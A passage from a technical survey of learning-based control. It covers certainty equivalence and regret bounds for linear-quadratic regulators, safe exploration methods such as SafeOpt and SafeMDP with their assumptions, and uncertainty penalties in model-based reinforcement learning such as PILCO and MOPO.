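| | a | b | Best feedback gain k | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 q |
| Weak system | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 1.528 q |

Suppose the true system is the weak one, but the first few measurements happen to favour the strong one. The learner applies k = 0.618. Both systems then follow x(t+1) = 0.382 x(t) + w(t), so further data fit both models equally well and the learner keeps using the wrong one. The resulting cost is 1.618 q per step, about 6% more than necessary, and it also matches the wrong model's prediction exactly.

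Now suppose the true system is the strong one, but the learner believes in the weak one and applies k = 0.382. The weak model predicts x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) and the strong one 0.618 x(t), so the learner soon detects its mistake from the data. Of the two models, the learner can get stuck only on the one with the higher control cost.

This asymmetry is general. If a wrong model traps a learner, the true system behaves exactly as that model predicts under the learner's control, so the cost is the same. The best control for the true system costs the same or less, so the wrong model's optimal cost is never lower than the true system's.

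P. R. Kumar and Arthur Becker used this fact to design a remedy in 1982. Their learner maximises the log-likelihood plus a bonus for models with a low optimal cost. The weight on the bonus grows without limit, but more slowly than time. In the example, the evidence for the strong system stops growing once the learner is trapped, so the bonus eventually outweighs it and the learner tries the weak system's control. If the system is weak, the new data confirm it. If it is strong, the evidence against the weak model grows in proportion to time and soon outweighs the bonus. The learner then returns to the strong model and repeats the test less and less often. Kumar and Becker proved that the long-run average cost is optimal.

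Reinforcement learning has a closely related method called optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimistic learner computes a confidence set that contains the true model with high probability, and acts on the model in the set with the lowest optimal cost. Like Kumar and Becker's learner, it tries models with low optimal cost until the data rule them out. But the width of its confidence set follows from the data and a chosen probability of error, which allows a bound on regret after any number of steps. Kumar and Becker's slowly growing weight gives a result only in the limit.

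Optimism and caution treat uncertainty in opposite ways but can produce similar controls. With a = r = 1 and b known only to be between 0.5 and 2, an optimistic controller uses b = 2, because regulation takes less effort when b is large. It applies k = 0.41, whereas an estimate of b = 1 would call for 0.62. This controller does not turn off, because it keeps using b = 2 until the data rule that value out.

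Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári used optimism in 2011 to bound the regret of controlling an unknown linear system. The bound grows as √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding the most favourable model in the confidence set is a nonconvex optimisation problem with no known efficient algorithm, and it was unclear whether this search was necessary.

### Why a little noise is enough

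Mania, Tu and Recht prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that when the model error is at most a sufficiently small ε, acting on the estimate raises the cost by at most a constant times ε². The cost has zero slope at the best feedback gain, so small departures from that gain raise it only slightly. In the scalar system with a = b = r = 1, overestimating b by 10% raises the average cost by 0.14%, and overestimating it by 20% raises the cost by 0.54%, about four times as much.

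An earlier method by Sarah Dean and colleagues chose a robust controller, one that works for every model within the error. Its guaranteed extra cost was proportional to ε, which for small ε is larger than the certainty-equivalent controller's. But the robust controller is guaranteed to stabilise the system at much larger errors. Mania, Tu and Recht conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

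The quadratic bound determines how much exploration noise to add. In the same scalar example, noise of variance s raises the cost of each step by about 2.6 s. An error of size α along the hidden line raises it by about 0.17 q α², and after T steps the expected α² is about q/(T s). If the learner had this final accuracy throughout, its regret would be roughly

2.6 T s + 0.17 q²/s

The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from not having explored enough. Their sum is lowest at s ≈ 0.26 q/√T, where it is about 1.33 q√T. Over 10,000 steps, the best exploration noise has only 5% of the standard deviation of the system's own noise, and the regret is less than 1% of the total cost. If T is not known in advance, the variance of the exploration noise can fall as 1/√t. If the extra cost is proportional to ε rather than ε², the same calculation gives a regret of order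 T^(2/3). Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times √T.

Some researchers conjectured that a cleverer method could achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, as it does in many problems with similarly curved cost functions. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that this is impossible for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). They take a system and its best feedback, then construct alternative systems along the hidden line. These all behave identically under that feedback but have different best feedbacks. A learner with low regret must tell the systems apart, which it can do only by departing from the original system's best feedback, and these departures add at least about √T to its regret.

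They also prove that certainty equivalence with simple added noise achieves the best possible regret, which grows as √(p² n T) for n states and p inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 states and one input, this is 10√T, compared with about 1,000√T for Mania, Tu and Recht's bound, which also needs stronger assumptions.

The lower bound depends on the penalty on control. Without that penalty, the best gain in the scalar system is k = a/b. At that gain, every model on the hidden line has the same ratio a/b and therefore the same best feedback, so the hidden error does no harm. This was the case for the minimum-variance regulators in the mills.

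Adding noise to the action that looks best is a poor way to explore in general reinforcement learning. If a learner in a maze must make 20 unpromising moves in a row to find a reward, and has a 10% chance of making each one, it succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Linear systems don't have this problem, because the learner can use the response to a small push in one state to predict the response to a large push in any other.

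### What the rate leaves out

These theorems assume the learner already has a controller that can keep the system stable. Lu and Mo (2021), in *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee*, call this a standard assumption and say such a controller is relatively easy to obtain through rough identification or special stabilising methods. How easy it is depends on the system. If the system is stable without control, doing nothing suffices. If a is 1.2, the deviation grows almost fortyfold in 20 steps without control, and acting on a poor estimate can be just as bad. With a = r = 1, an estimated gain of 0.5 and a true gain of 3, the certainty-equivalent controller applies k = 0.78. Each step then multiplies the deviation by −1.34, and after ten steps it is 19 times as large.

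In Simchowitz and Foster's analysis, the learner can check for this danger by using the estimates and a bound on their error to test whether the new controller is certain to stabilise the true system. Until the test succeeds, the learner has to use the initial controller.

Regret also adds up losses regardless of when they occur. In the scalar example, the rough calculation gave a regret of about 133 q over 10,000 steps. That total could come from a tiny loss at every step or from a single deviation of about 11.5 noise standard deviations in the first minute. Over 100 million steps, the same √T rate would allow a single deviation of more than 100 standard deviations. A √T guarantee therefore becomes less informative about the early steps as the horizon grows.

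The constants can also be very large. Simchowitz and Foster bound the extra cost of an estimation error by 142 P⁸ times the squared error, where P measures the cost of controlling the true system. In the scalar example, P is 1.618, so the constant is about 6,700, whereas a direct calculation for an error in b gives about 0.2. The theorem is meant to establish the rate, and its constant has to hold for every system. An engineer could not use the bound to decide whether a particular machine is safe to experiment on.

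The bounds also hold only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Lu and Mo point out that the chance of failure, 1% in this example, is fixed in advance, so it does not shrink however long the learner runs. When the bounds fail, the learner may apply a controller that makes the system unstable.

### Learning what the final controller needs

No method can improve on the √T rate, so better exploration can only reduce the constants and the regret in the early steps, when harm is most likely. Targeted exploration tries to reduce the uncertainty that most affects how well the eventual controller performs. Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, divide the available time into intervals and choose a feedback gain and a noise covariance for each. The covariance sets how strong the noise is on each input and how it is correlated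 across inputs. For every plan, the algorithm predicts how much information the noise will yield and how much that information will lower the guaranteed cost of later intervals. The prediction holds the current estimates fixed and updates only their uncertainty, so an efficient optimisation method can solve the problem.

They tested the targeted method on a simulated system with three states and two inputs, over 1,000 steps and 100 trials. They compared it with a controller that did not explore and one that increased its exploration noise until its worst-case cost for the current interval matched that of the targeted method. The controller without exploration often had the lowest cost at first, but the targeted method had the lowest total cost by the end. The targeted method also had lower costs than the controller with untargeted noise, despite gathering less information. The total amount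 of information gathered is therefore a poor measure of exploration, as the experiments with a fixed exploration bonus also suggested. The targeted method also did better than untargeted noise on a physical servomotor coupled to a simulated system, though over only five trials.

Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, consider planning for the worst case too conservative. Their controller minimises the cost predicted by the best estimate, provided that it stabilises every model in a high-probability set. Exploration then serves specifically to reduce the uncertainty that prevents the certainty-equivalent controller from meeting this condition. Once that uncertainty is gone, the designer can use the certainty-equivalent controller, and its quadratic bound applies.

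Random noise may by chance excite the system less than planned. Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, therefore explore with a sum of sine waves at chosen frequencies and optimise their amplitudes. Before running the experiment, they can then compute a lower bound on the information it will yield, which holds with a chosen probability. They design the later controller at the same time, as a formula that depends on the estimates still to come, so the performance guarantee covers the change in the estimates, which earlier targeted methods ignored. The guarantee relies on statistical bounds for very long experiments, and all the exploration comes before the final controller takes over, as with the relay auto-tuner.

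### Suspending the learned controller

Lu and Mo deal with the remaining probability of failure. They call a policy destabilising if its long-run average cost would be infinite, and a learning process safe if it never applies such a policy, whatever the noise. Their algorithm assumes that the system is stable without control or that a known feedback has already stabilised it.

After a short warm-up with random inputs, the algorithm normally applies the certainty-equivalent control plus noise whose size falls as k^(−β), where k is now the step number. If the size of the state or of the learned feedback gain reaches log k, the algorithm sets the learned input to zero for about log k steps and lets the stable system bring the state back. The threshold rises from 4.6 at step 100 to 13.8 at step one million, and the pause lengthens from 5 steps to 14. The exploration noise continues during the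 pause, so learning continues too, unlike in turn-off.

The threshold has to grow because noise would keep pushing the state across a fixed one, interrupting even the optimal controller indefinitely. The loss from these interruptions falls roughly exponentially with the square of the threshold, so it soon becomes negligible as the threshold grows. The pause also has to grow, because frequent switching between the two modes can make the state oscillate.

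As before, β balances the extra cost from the noise, which falls as k^(−2β), against the extra cost from estimation error, which falls as k^(−(1−2β)). The two fall equally fast at β = 1/4, where the extra cost per step shrinks almost as fast as 1/√k. Summed over T steps, this matches Simchowitz and Foster's √T rate. The result holds with probability one, so the learner converges to the optimal controller in almost every run.

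This notion of safety is weak. It rules out an infinite average cost but not a large temporary deviation, and Lu and Mo note that their definition does not guarantee stable trajectories. A rule that tolerates a state of 9 at step 10,000 does not protect a machine that must keep |x| below 1.2. The rule also becomes more permissive over time, on the grounds that the learned controller will have become more reliable.

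### Beyond linear systems

The tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the success of the linear theory to three simplifications: exploration is easy, estimation and control can be designed separately, and the optimal controller has a closed form. It notes that these often fail in real systems. The tutorial focuses on bilinear systems, in which the control multiplies the state, as when a valve or a variable resistor regulates a flow.

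One of their examples is a capacitor charging through a variable resistor. The state x is its voltage, the control u is the conductance of the resistor, and V is the voltage of the source. Over a short time step h, with capacitance C and added noise, the voltage follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + (h/C) u(t) (V − x(t)) + w(t)

If C is unknown, the information one step gives about it is proportional to u² (V − x)². With a 5-volt source, the same control gives 2,500 times as much information at 0 volts as at 4.9 volts. When the capacitor is almost fully charged, adding noise to the control therefore gives the learner almost no information about C. The learner would first have to move the state, but an algorithm that only perturbs the action it estimates to be best does not plan to do so.

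In another example, a thermal sensor measures the heat in a circuit, which is proportional to the current times the applied voltage. If the voltage is the control, setting it to zero makes the measurement independent of the current. Probing can therefore be useful even when every coefficient is known, and estimation and control can no longer be designed separately. Sattar and colleagues review controllers that plan over belief states a limited number of steps ahead in such systems. They say that learning a bilinear system while controlling it still poses open problems.

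## Exploring only where safety can be certified

Lu and Mo's controller can tolerate a large deviation because the system it controls is stable and brings the state back once the learned input stops. A rover in a crater cannot recover this way. If a mistake is irreversible, the learner has to establish that a trial is acceptable before making it, using only evidence from other trials.

### A way home

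Moldovan and Abbeel accept an exploration policy only if the agent could probably return to its starting state whenever someone recalled it. The designer sets the minimum probability of return, called the safety level. Among the policies that meet it, the agent follows the one with the highest expected reward, including an exploration bonus.

In one example, an agent explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. Each height is equally likely until the agent sees the square from a neighbouring one. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. It could move to a promising area in the east, but the way back leads through an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would block it. The chance of getting back is therefore 0.8, so an agent with a safety level of 1 does not go.

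A certainty-equivalent planner fails here because it replaces the uncertain map with its average. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb back succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so it is certain to get home eventually. On the real map, the route is either open or permanently blocked, so trying again does not help.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model, which is easy to plan with, but add a penalty for uncertainty. Each attempt at a move that succeeds with probability p incurs a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 in the example, where p = 0.8. In the averaged model the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the expected total penalty is 0.4 and the calculated chance of return is 0.6. They prove that the calculated chance of return is never higher than the true one. In the example, the calculated chance of failure is twice the true one, so the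 agent may reject trips that are safe enough.

They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it explored for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each run reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of its total uncertainty.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
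|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

The rover without a constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a safety level of 0.98 to the averaged model did just as badly. The constraint helped exploration here because the terrain had traps. If the agent could always get back, the constraint would exclude nothing, and the algorithm's stricter version could only slow the agent down.

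### Growing a safe set

Moldovan and Abbeel's method gives no guarantee about how much the agent will eventually explore. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) provides one for problems in which the learner does not move between states. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, picks one setting at a time, such as a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, and receives a noisy measurement of its value. Every setting it tries must have a value above a threshold. Since one trial does not affect which settings are available for the next, SafeOpt never needs to return to an earlier state.

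Let f(s) be the unknown value of setting s, and let the threshold be 0. SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which determines how strongly the values of two settings are correlated. After each measurement, Bayes' rule gives every setting, including those the learner has never tried, a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). These play the same role as the mean and variance of a single unknown gain.

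The algorithm uses them to compute an interval, μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where a larger β makes the interval wider and the algorithm more cautious. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound ℓ(s) never decreases and the upper bound U(s) never increases.

Certification also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which f can change. The learner starts from at least one setting that it knows to be safe. A new setting s′ joins the safe set if some setting s already in the set satisfies

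ℓ(s) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ 0

The algorithm then looks for two kinds of safe setting worth testing. An expander could enlarge the safe set if its value turned out to be as high as U(s). A potential maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so it could still be the best setting. SafeOpt tests whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest interval.

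Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested setting is safe and the algorithm eventually finds one whose value is within ε of the best reachable value. A setting is reachable if a learner that knew f to within ε could certify it as safe through repeated certification from the starting set. The theorem's bound on the number of tests grows with the size of the reachable set and somewhat faster than 1/ε².

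In a test on recorded responses to 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable configurations and very rarely chose an unsafe one, whereas an optimistic algorithm without the safety rule soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted the method to tune a flying robot's controller. That version uses no Lipschitz constant and certifies a setting only from the Gaussian process's confidence interval. Schoellig and colleagues say that tuning a small number of controller parameters this way takes only a few trials directly on the hardware.

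### A safe region out of reach

Suppose the settings lie on a line and L = 2. The learner tests the setting at 0 and obtains a lower bound of 1. The value cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.5, so every setting up to 0.5 is now certified. Suppose the upper bound at 0.5 is 1.8. A lower bound that high would certify settings up to 1.4, so 0.5 is an expander. The learner tests it and obtains a lower bound of 0.6, which extends the safe set by 0.3, to 0.8.

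Suppose the true value falls linearly from 1.1 at 0 to 0.7 at 0.5, and then linearly to 0 at 1. If every lower bound is 0.1 below the true value, the next tests extend the safe set to 0.89 and then to 0.917. The steps shrink, and the edge of the set approaches 0.929, where the true value is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.

Now suppose that the value is negative between 1 and 1.2 but rises to 1.5 at 2, the best setting. SafeOpt never reaches that setting. At a safe setting a distance d from the gap, the true value is at most 2d, because it falls to 0 at the edge of the gap and changes by at most 2 per unit. A valid lower bound is no higher than the true value, so a test there can certify settings at most d away, which is no further than the edge of the gap. No test can therefore certify a setting on the other side, however precise the measurements or narrow the gap.

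*BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to thermoacoustic control, points out this limitation for disjoint safe regions. The designer can remove it by starting with a known safe setting in each region. An algorithm that certifies safety directly from the Gaussian process could also cross a gap between regions if the kernel made the far side predictable, for instance because f is known to be periodic. Under the usual kernels, this seldom helps because uncertainty increases with distance from the data.

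### Reaching a place and returning from it

A robot cannot jump from one state to another as SafeOpt jumps between settings, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to account for movement between states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but not which states are safe. It adds a state to its safe set only if the Lipschitz rule certifies the state, the agent can reach it in one step from the current set, and a path through certified states leads back to that set.

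SafeMDP then chooses the most uncertain expander and takes the shortest safe path to it. Because only safety is uncertain, not movement, an ordinary route search can check for a safe way back, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's more general method has to solve a large linear program at every step. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without visiting an unsafe state.

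SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.

Removing parts of the algorithm showed what each one contributed. Without the requirement that it be able to get back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that tested the most uncertain safe transition, whether or not the result could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

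### What the experiments are for

Like a dual controller, these learners choose actions partly to gain information. Their setting adds a hard safety constraint and a known safe start to Feldbaum's problem. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* that dual control methods generally do not consider safety constraints.

With a safety constraint, better knowledge not only helps the controller choose among its actions, as in the original problem, but also affects which actions are allowed. In the scalar example with a 5% limit on the chance of crossing |x| = 1.2, the rule forbids a control of −1 but allows one of −0.25, which makes the gain much less uncertain. If the state were then 1 again and the estimate still 1, a control of −1 would be allowed, because its chance of crossing |x| = 1.2 would have fallen from 23% to about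 0.2%.

A dual controller with this constraint would calculate how much a wider choice of actions would improve its later performance. SafeOpt does not calculate this. It may test an expander because the interval there is wide, even if the settings it could help certify as safe are unlikely to perform well. It also ignores how many trials remain, so it may use the last one to certify settings it will never use. The fixed exploration bonus had the same weakness in Klenske and Hennig's timing experiment.

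A learner should also expand the set of settings it knows to be safe, because it may have to test poor settings to reach the best one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines expansion and the search for the best value separately. A learner that chooses tests only to expand the safe set keeps testing near the border, even after the set has stopped growing, until the uncertainty there is very small. A learner that chooses tests only for information about the best value stops expanding the set once the best setting no longer seems likely to be near the border, although a better one may lie beyond it. The proposed algorithm alternates between the two kinds of test.

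### Stuck or turned off

In both turn-off and a blocked safe set, the learner avoids the actions that would reduce its uncertainty, so the uncertainty remains. The two are most alike when the confidence intervals are too wide. Suppose the mean at the first setting is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. An interval extending two standard deviations either side of the mean gives the lower bound of 1 in the example, but one extending 22 standard deviations gives a lower bound of 0 and certifies no other setting. As with the cautious controller, greater uncertainty leads to less informative action. However, SafeOpt can still narrow the interval by repeating the test at the first setting, whereas a cautious controller's input shrinks towards zero.

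Safe-UCB, a simpler algorithm that Sui and colleagues used for comparison, can skip safe and informative tests, much as the cautious regulator skipped a slightly larger control. It always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. If the settings at the edge of the safe set have low values, it never tests them, so the set stops growing and the learner settles on a local optimum. In 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value on average than Safe-UCB did.

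The similarity to turn-off ends when the learner reaches an unsafe gap. A small probe ends turn-off with little loss of performance, and noise may eventually push the state far enough for the cautious controller to start learning again. At the gap, no permitted test would help, nor would waiting. The learner may know every value on its own side almost exactly and still stop, because the designer has forbidden the only tests that could reveal what lies beyond. Under a strict prohibition, stopping is the correct decision.

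### What the guarantees assume

The certificates are valid only if f can't change faster than L allows. If f can change by 3 per unit rather than 2, a lower bound of 1 guarantees safety only up to 0.33, and the value at 0.5 could be as low as −0.5, but SafeOpt with L = 2 would still certify that setting. Choosing a larger L as a precaution makes the learner slower and can stop it early. If the settings in the example are 0.05 apart, the safe set grows to 0.90 with L = 2 but only to 0.80 with L = 4.

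The confidence intervals need a further assumption, an upper bound B on the norm of f in the function space that belongs to the kernel (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). The norm is large for functions that vary widely or sharply by the kernel's standards. Sui and colleagues' theorem uses

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the test and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about f. With B and γ both equal to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, β is about 8,000 at the first test. For the Mars simulation Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which makes the intervals more than 60 times narrower. They explain that this choice aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. The simulation therefore supports the design of the algorithm but does not test the theorem.

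Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical interval with a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, typically between 2 and 4. They tested a multiple of 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the valid formula requires a multiple of at least 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets and checked whether the function stayed inside the interval everywhere. On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. This large spread suggests that the heuristic almost always worked for some functions and usually failed for others, and a designer cannot tell in advance which kind the real function is.

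Fiedler and colleagues checked those intervals over a wider range than the data covered, so many of the errors may be at settings that SafeOpt would never have certified. For this reason, they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, from random safe starting points. In 2,862 of the runs, it tested at least one unsafe setting. The task was fairly hard because the safety threshold was only slightly below the function's average value, but SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, and it might have neither in a real application.

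Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses more recent bounds that are valid and often not much wider than the heuristics. It still requires the norm bound B. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that setting B too high makes the learner overly conservative, while setting it too low may lead to unsafe exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

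One response is to estimate the norm from data, as PACSBO does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the algorithm is safe with high probability. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating Lipschitz constants because the tests that supply the data must already be safe. The objection seems to apply to the norm as well, since data from a smooth safe region cannot rule out a sharp drop elsewhere without an assumption that connects the two regions.

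Fiedler and colleagues' other remedy, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety rule. It certifies settings from the measurements, the Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to decide what to test next. If the Gaussian process is badly wrong, the learner may choose poor tests but not unsafe ones. In their simulations, LoSBO also outperformed existing methods on several classes of function. The designer still has to know L, but an engineer is more likely to know how fast a quantity can change than its norm in an abstract function space.

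### Random movement, cars and unknown dynamics

SafeMDP assumes that each action has one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows random transitions. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe given current knowledge and an optimistic set of states that may prove safe. The agent must be able to reach any state it explores safely from the current safe set, and return to that set, despite the random transitions.

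A car cannot stop instantly or turn on the spot, so a position that is safe at low speed may be unsafe at high speed. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Manish Prajapat and colleagues (2025) therefore plan whole trajectories that respect the vehicle's dynamics. They prove that exploration finishes after a bounded number of measurements and is safe with a probability as close to one as the designer chooses. Their algorithm, SageMPC, directs its measurements towards a goal and replans as it learns. They demonstrated it on a simulated car in unknown surroundings. Its measurements are more closely tied to the task than SafeOpt's, but it does not value information through an expected cost-to-go, as a dual controller would.

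ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025, also learns the dynamics. It looks for trajectories where its model is uncertain, but only among policies that meet the safety limit even under a pessimistic prediction. Under assumptions about smoothness and calibrated uncertainty, ActSafe provably stays safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The safety limit applies to an expected total cost, which is weaker than SafeOpt's requirement that every trial be safe.

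They also built a version for large problems, including control from camera images. They reported that it achieved leading results on difficult exploration tasks in standard simulated benchmarks while keeping to the safety limits. That version relies on neural networks, and it is hard to verify that they are calibrated as the proof assumes.

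## Penalising uncertain actions in reinforcement learning with learned models

Whereas SafeOpt forbids every setting it cannot certify as safe, an agent that plans with a learned model can keep all its actions available and penalise those with uncertain outcomes, as the cautious controller does with its v u² term. An influential example in reinforcement learning is PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011 as a method for learning robot controllers from little data.

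PILCO fits a Gaussian process to all the transitions it has recorded. To evaluate a policy, it predicts a probability distribution over the state, one step at a time, and adds up the expected costs. The spread of each distribution reflects both noise and uncertainty about the model. PILCO then adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the total expected cost, runs the policy on the real system for one trial, refits the model with the new data included, and repeats the process.

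PILCO keeps its model fixed within each planned trajectory, so it never calculates how data from the next trial would improve the model, and it gives a policy no credit for producing informative data. Like the cautious controller, PILCO accounts for its current uncertainty and learns passively from whatever data its trials produce.

PILCO also treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Suppose a = 1 and the controller applies u = 1 ten times. The same error in b repeats at every step, so uncertainty about b adds 100v to the variance of the final state. Treating the errors as independent adds v at each step, for a total of only 10v. The averaged map in Moldovan and Abbeel's example had the same flaw, because it treated each retry of a blocked climb as independent of earlier attempts.

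### A cost that levels off

With a quadratic cost, uncertainty always makes an action look worse. PILCO uses a cost that saturates, which in the scalar system is

1 − exp(−x²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how close to the target counts as close. Far from the target the cost is nearly 1 wherever the state is, so a bad surprise adds almost nothing and a good one can save a lot. Averaging this cost over a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance s² shows that more spread lowers the expected cost whenever μ² is larger than ℓ² + s².

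Suppose a, v and ℓ equal 1, q is 0.01, and the estimated gain m is 0. The cautious controller then applies no control. At x = 3, a controller that minimises the saturating cost over one step applies a control of about 2.8 or −2.8, which lowers the expected cost from 0.99 to 0.80. This control also cuts the variance of b from 1 to about 0.001. At x = 0.5, the same controller applies no control.

The saturating cost can thus prevent turn-off, but it does not reward gaining information. The controller would choose the same control even if the gain changed at random after every step, so that nothing it learned could be used later. Unlike Åström and Helmersson's optimal controller, it explores far from the target, where the cost is already near its maximum and an uncertain action can raise it only slightly.

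### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. The dataset contains states, actions, rewards and next states collected by another policy, called the behaviour policy. Driving logs and medical records are typical sources, since trial and error would be dangerous in driving and medicine.

A model fitted to such data is least reliable for actions the behaviour policy rarely took, and a planner tends to pick those actions. If 100 untried actions are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the model overestimates the action that looks best by about 2.5 on average. An online learner would try that action and correct its model, but an offline learner cannot try it.

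Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore train the policy inside the learned model with a reduced reward,

r̃(s, u) = r(s, u) − λ e(s, u)

Here r is the predicted reward for taking action u in state s, e is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ is a weight.

Their argument for this penalty starts by comparing one policy's return in the model with its return in reality. The reward function is the same in both, so the returns can differ only because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Such an error matters only to the extent that it changes the reward the agent can expect from then on. Assume that this future reward is at most c in size, and that e is at least the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. This distance is the largest possible difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions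 with values from −1 to 1. Then the true return is at least the predicted return minus γ c times the discounted sum of e along the predicted path, where γ is the discount factor. With λ = γ c, the penalised return therefore never overstates the true one.

The learned policy's return is therefore at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The penalty counts twice because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by that amount, and the algorithm then subtracts the penalty as well. The behaviour policy's total penalty should be small, because the model was trained on plenty of data from it, so the learned policy should do about as well or better.

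The penalty weight λ required for the guarantee is very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. A model error of 0.01 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step.

### Two penalties and their weights

In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ instead of using this weight. They train several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and take the largest predicted spread as e. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and that the user should raise λ if e understates the true error and lower it if e overstates it.

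It is also unclear whether e measures the right thing. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, methods of this kind typically measure how much the networks' predictions differ, which reflects a lack of data. But the spread that each network predicts is mainly an estimate of noise. Penalising that spread would be like penalising q in the scalar system when the problem is v. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO was originally tested with only this measure, and that later researchers tested others in the same algorithm.

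The cost function fixes the weight of the cautious controller's penalty, v u², so the designer does not have to choose it. MOPO's penalty comes from a lower bound on the return and grows with the size of the model's prediction error rather than its square. In the scalar system, the error in the predicted next state is |b − m| |u|, so a comparable penalty is λ √v |u|.

The difference in shape matters for small controls. The square of a small control is negligible, so the cautious controller always acts when m and x are both nonzero. The linear penalty is significant even for small controls, so the best control is exactly zero when λ √v is at least 2 |a m x|. The table shows the linear penalty applied to the earlier example, with a, x, m and r equal to 1, v = 10 and q = 0.1. As before, the expected costs leave out the noise.

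| Penalty | Control u | Expected cost | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| v u² (cautious) | −0.083 | 0.917 | 5.9 |
| λ √v \|u\|, λ = 0.1 | −0.42 | 2.28 | 0.53 |
| λ √v \|u\|, λ = 0.5 | −0.105 | 0.922 | 4.8 |
| λ √v \|u\|, λ = 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |

A weight of 0.5 is nearly ideal here. With a weight of 0.1 the controller is not cautious enough, and with a weight of 1 it does not act at all. The right weight is hard to find offline, because comparing candidates properly requires running them on the real system.

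### How well the penalty works

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets from simulated walking and running robots. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalised model-based algorithm it extends, on 11 of 12 datasets. The table gives four of them, including the exception. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. BRAC-v is a model-free method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy.

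| Dataset | MOPO | MBPO | Imitating the data | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed skill | 67.5 | 49.8 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 63.3 | 9.7 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
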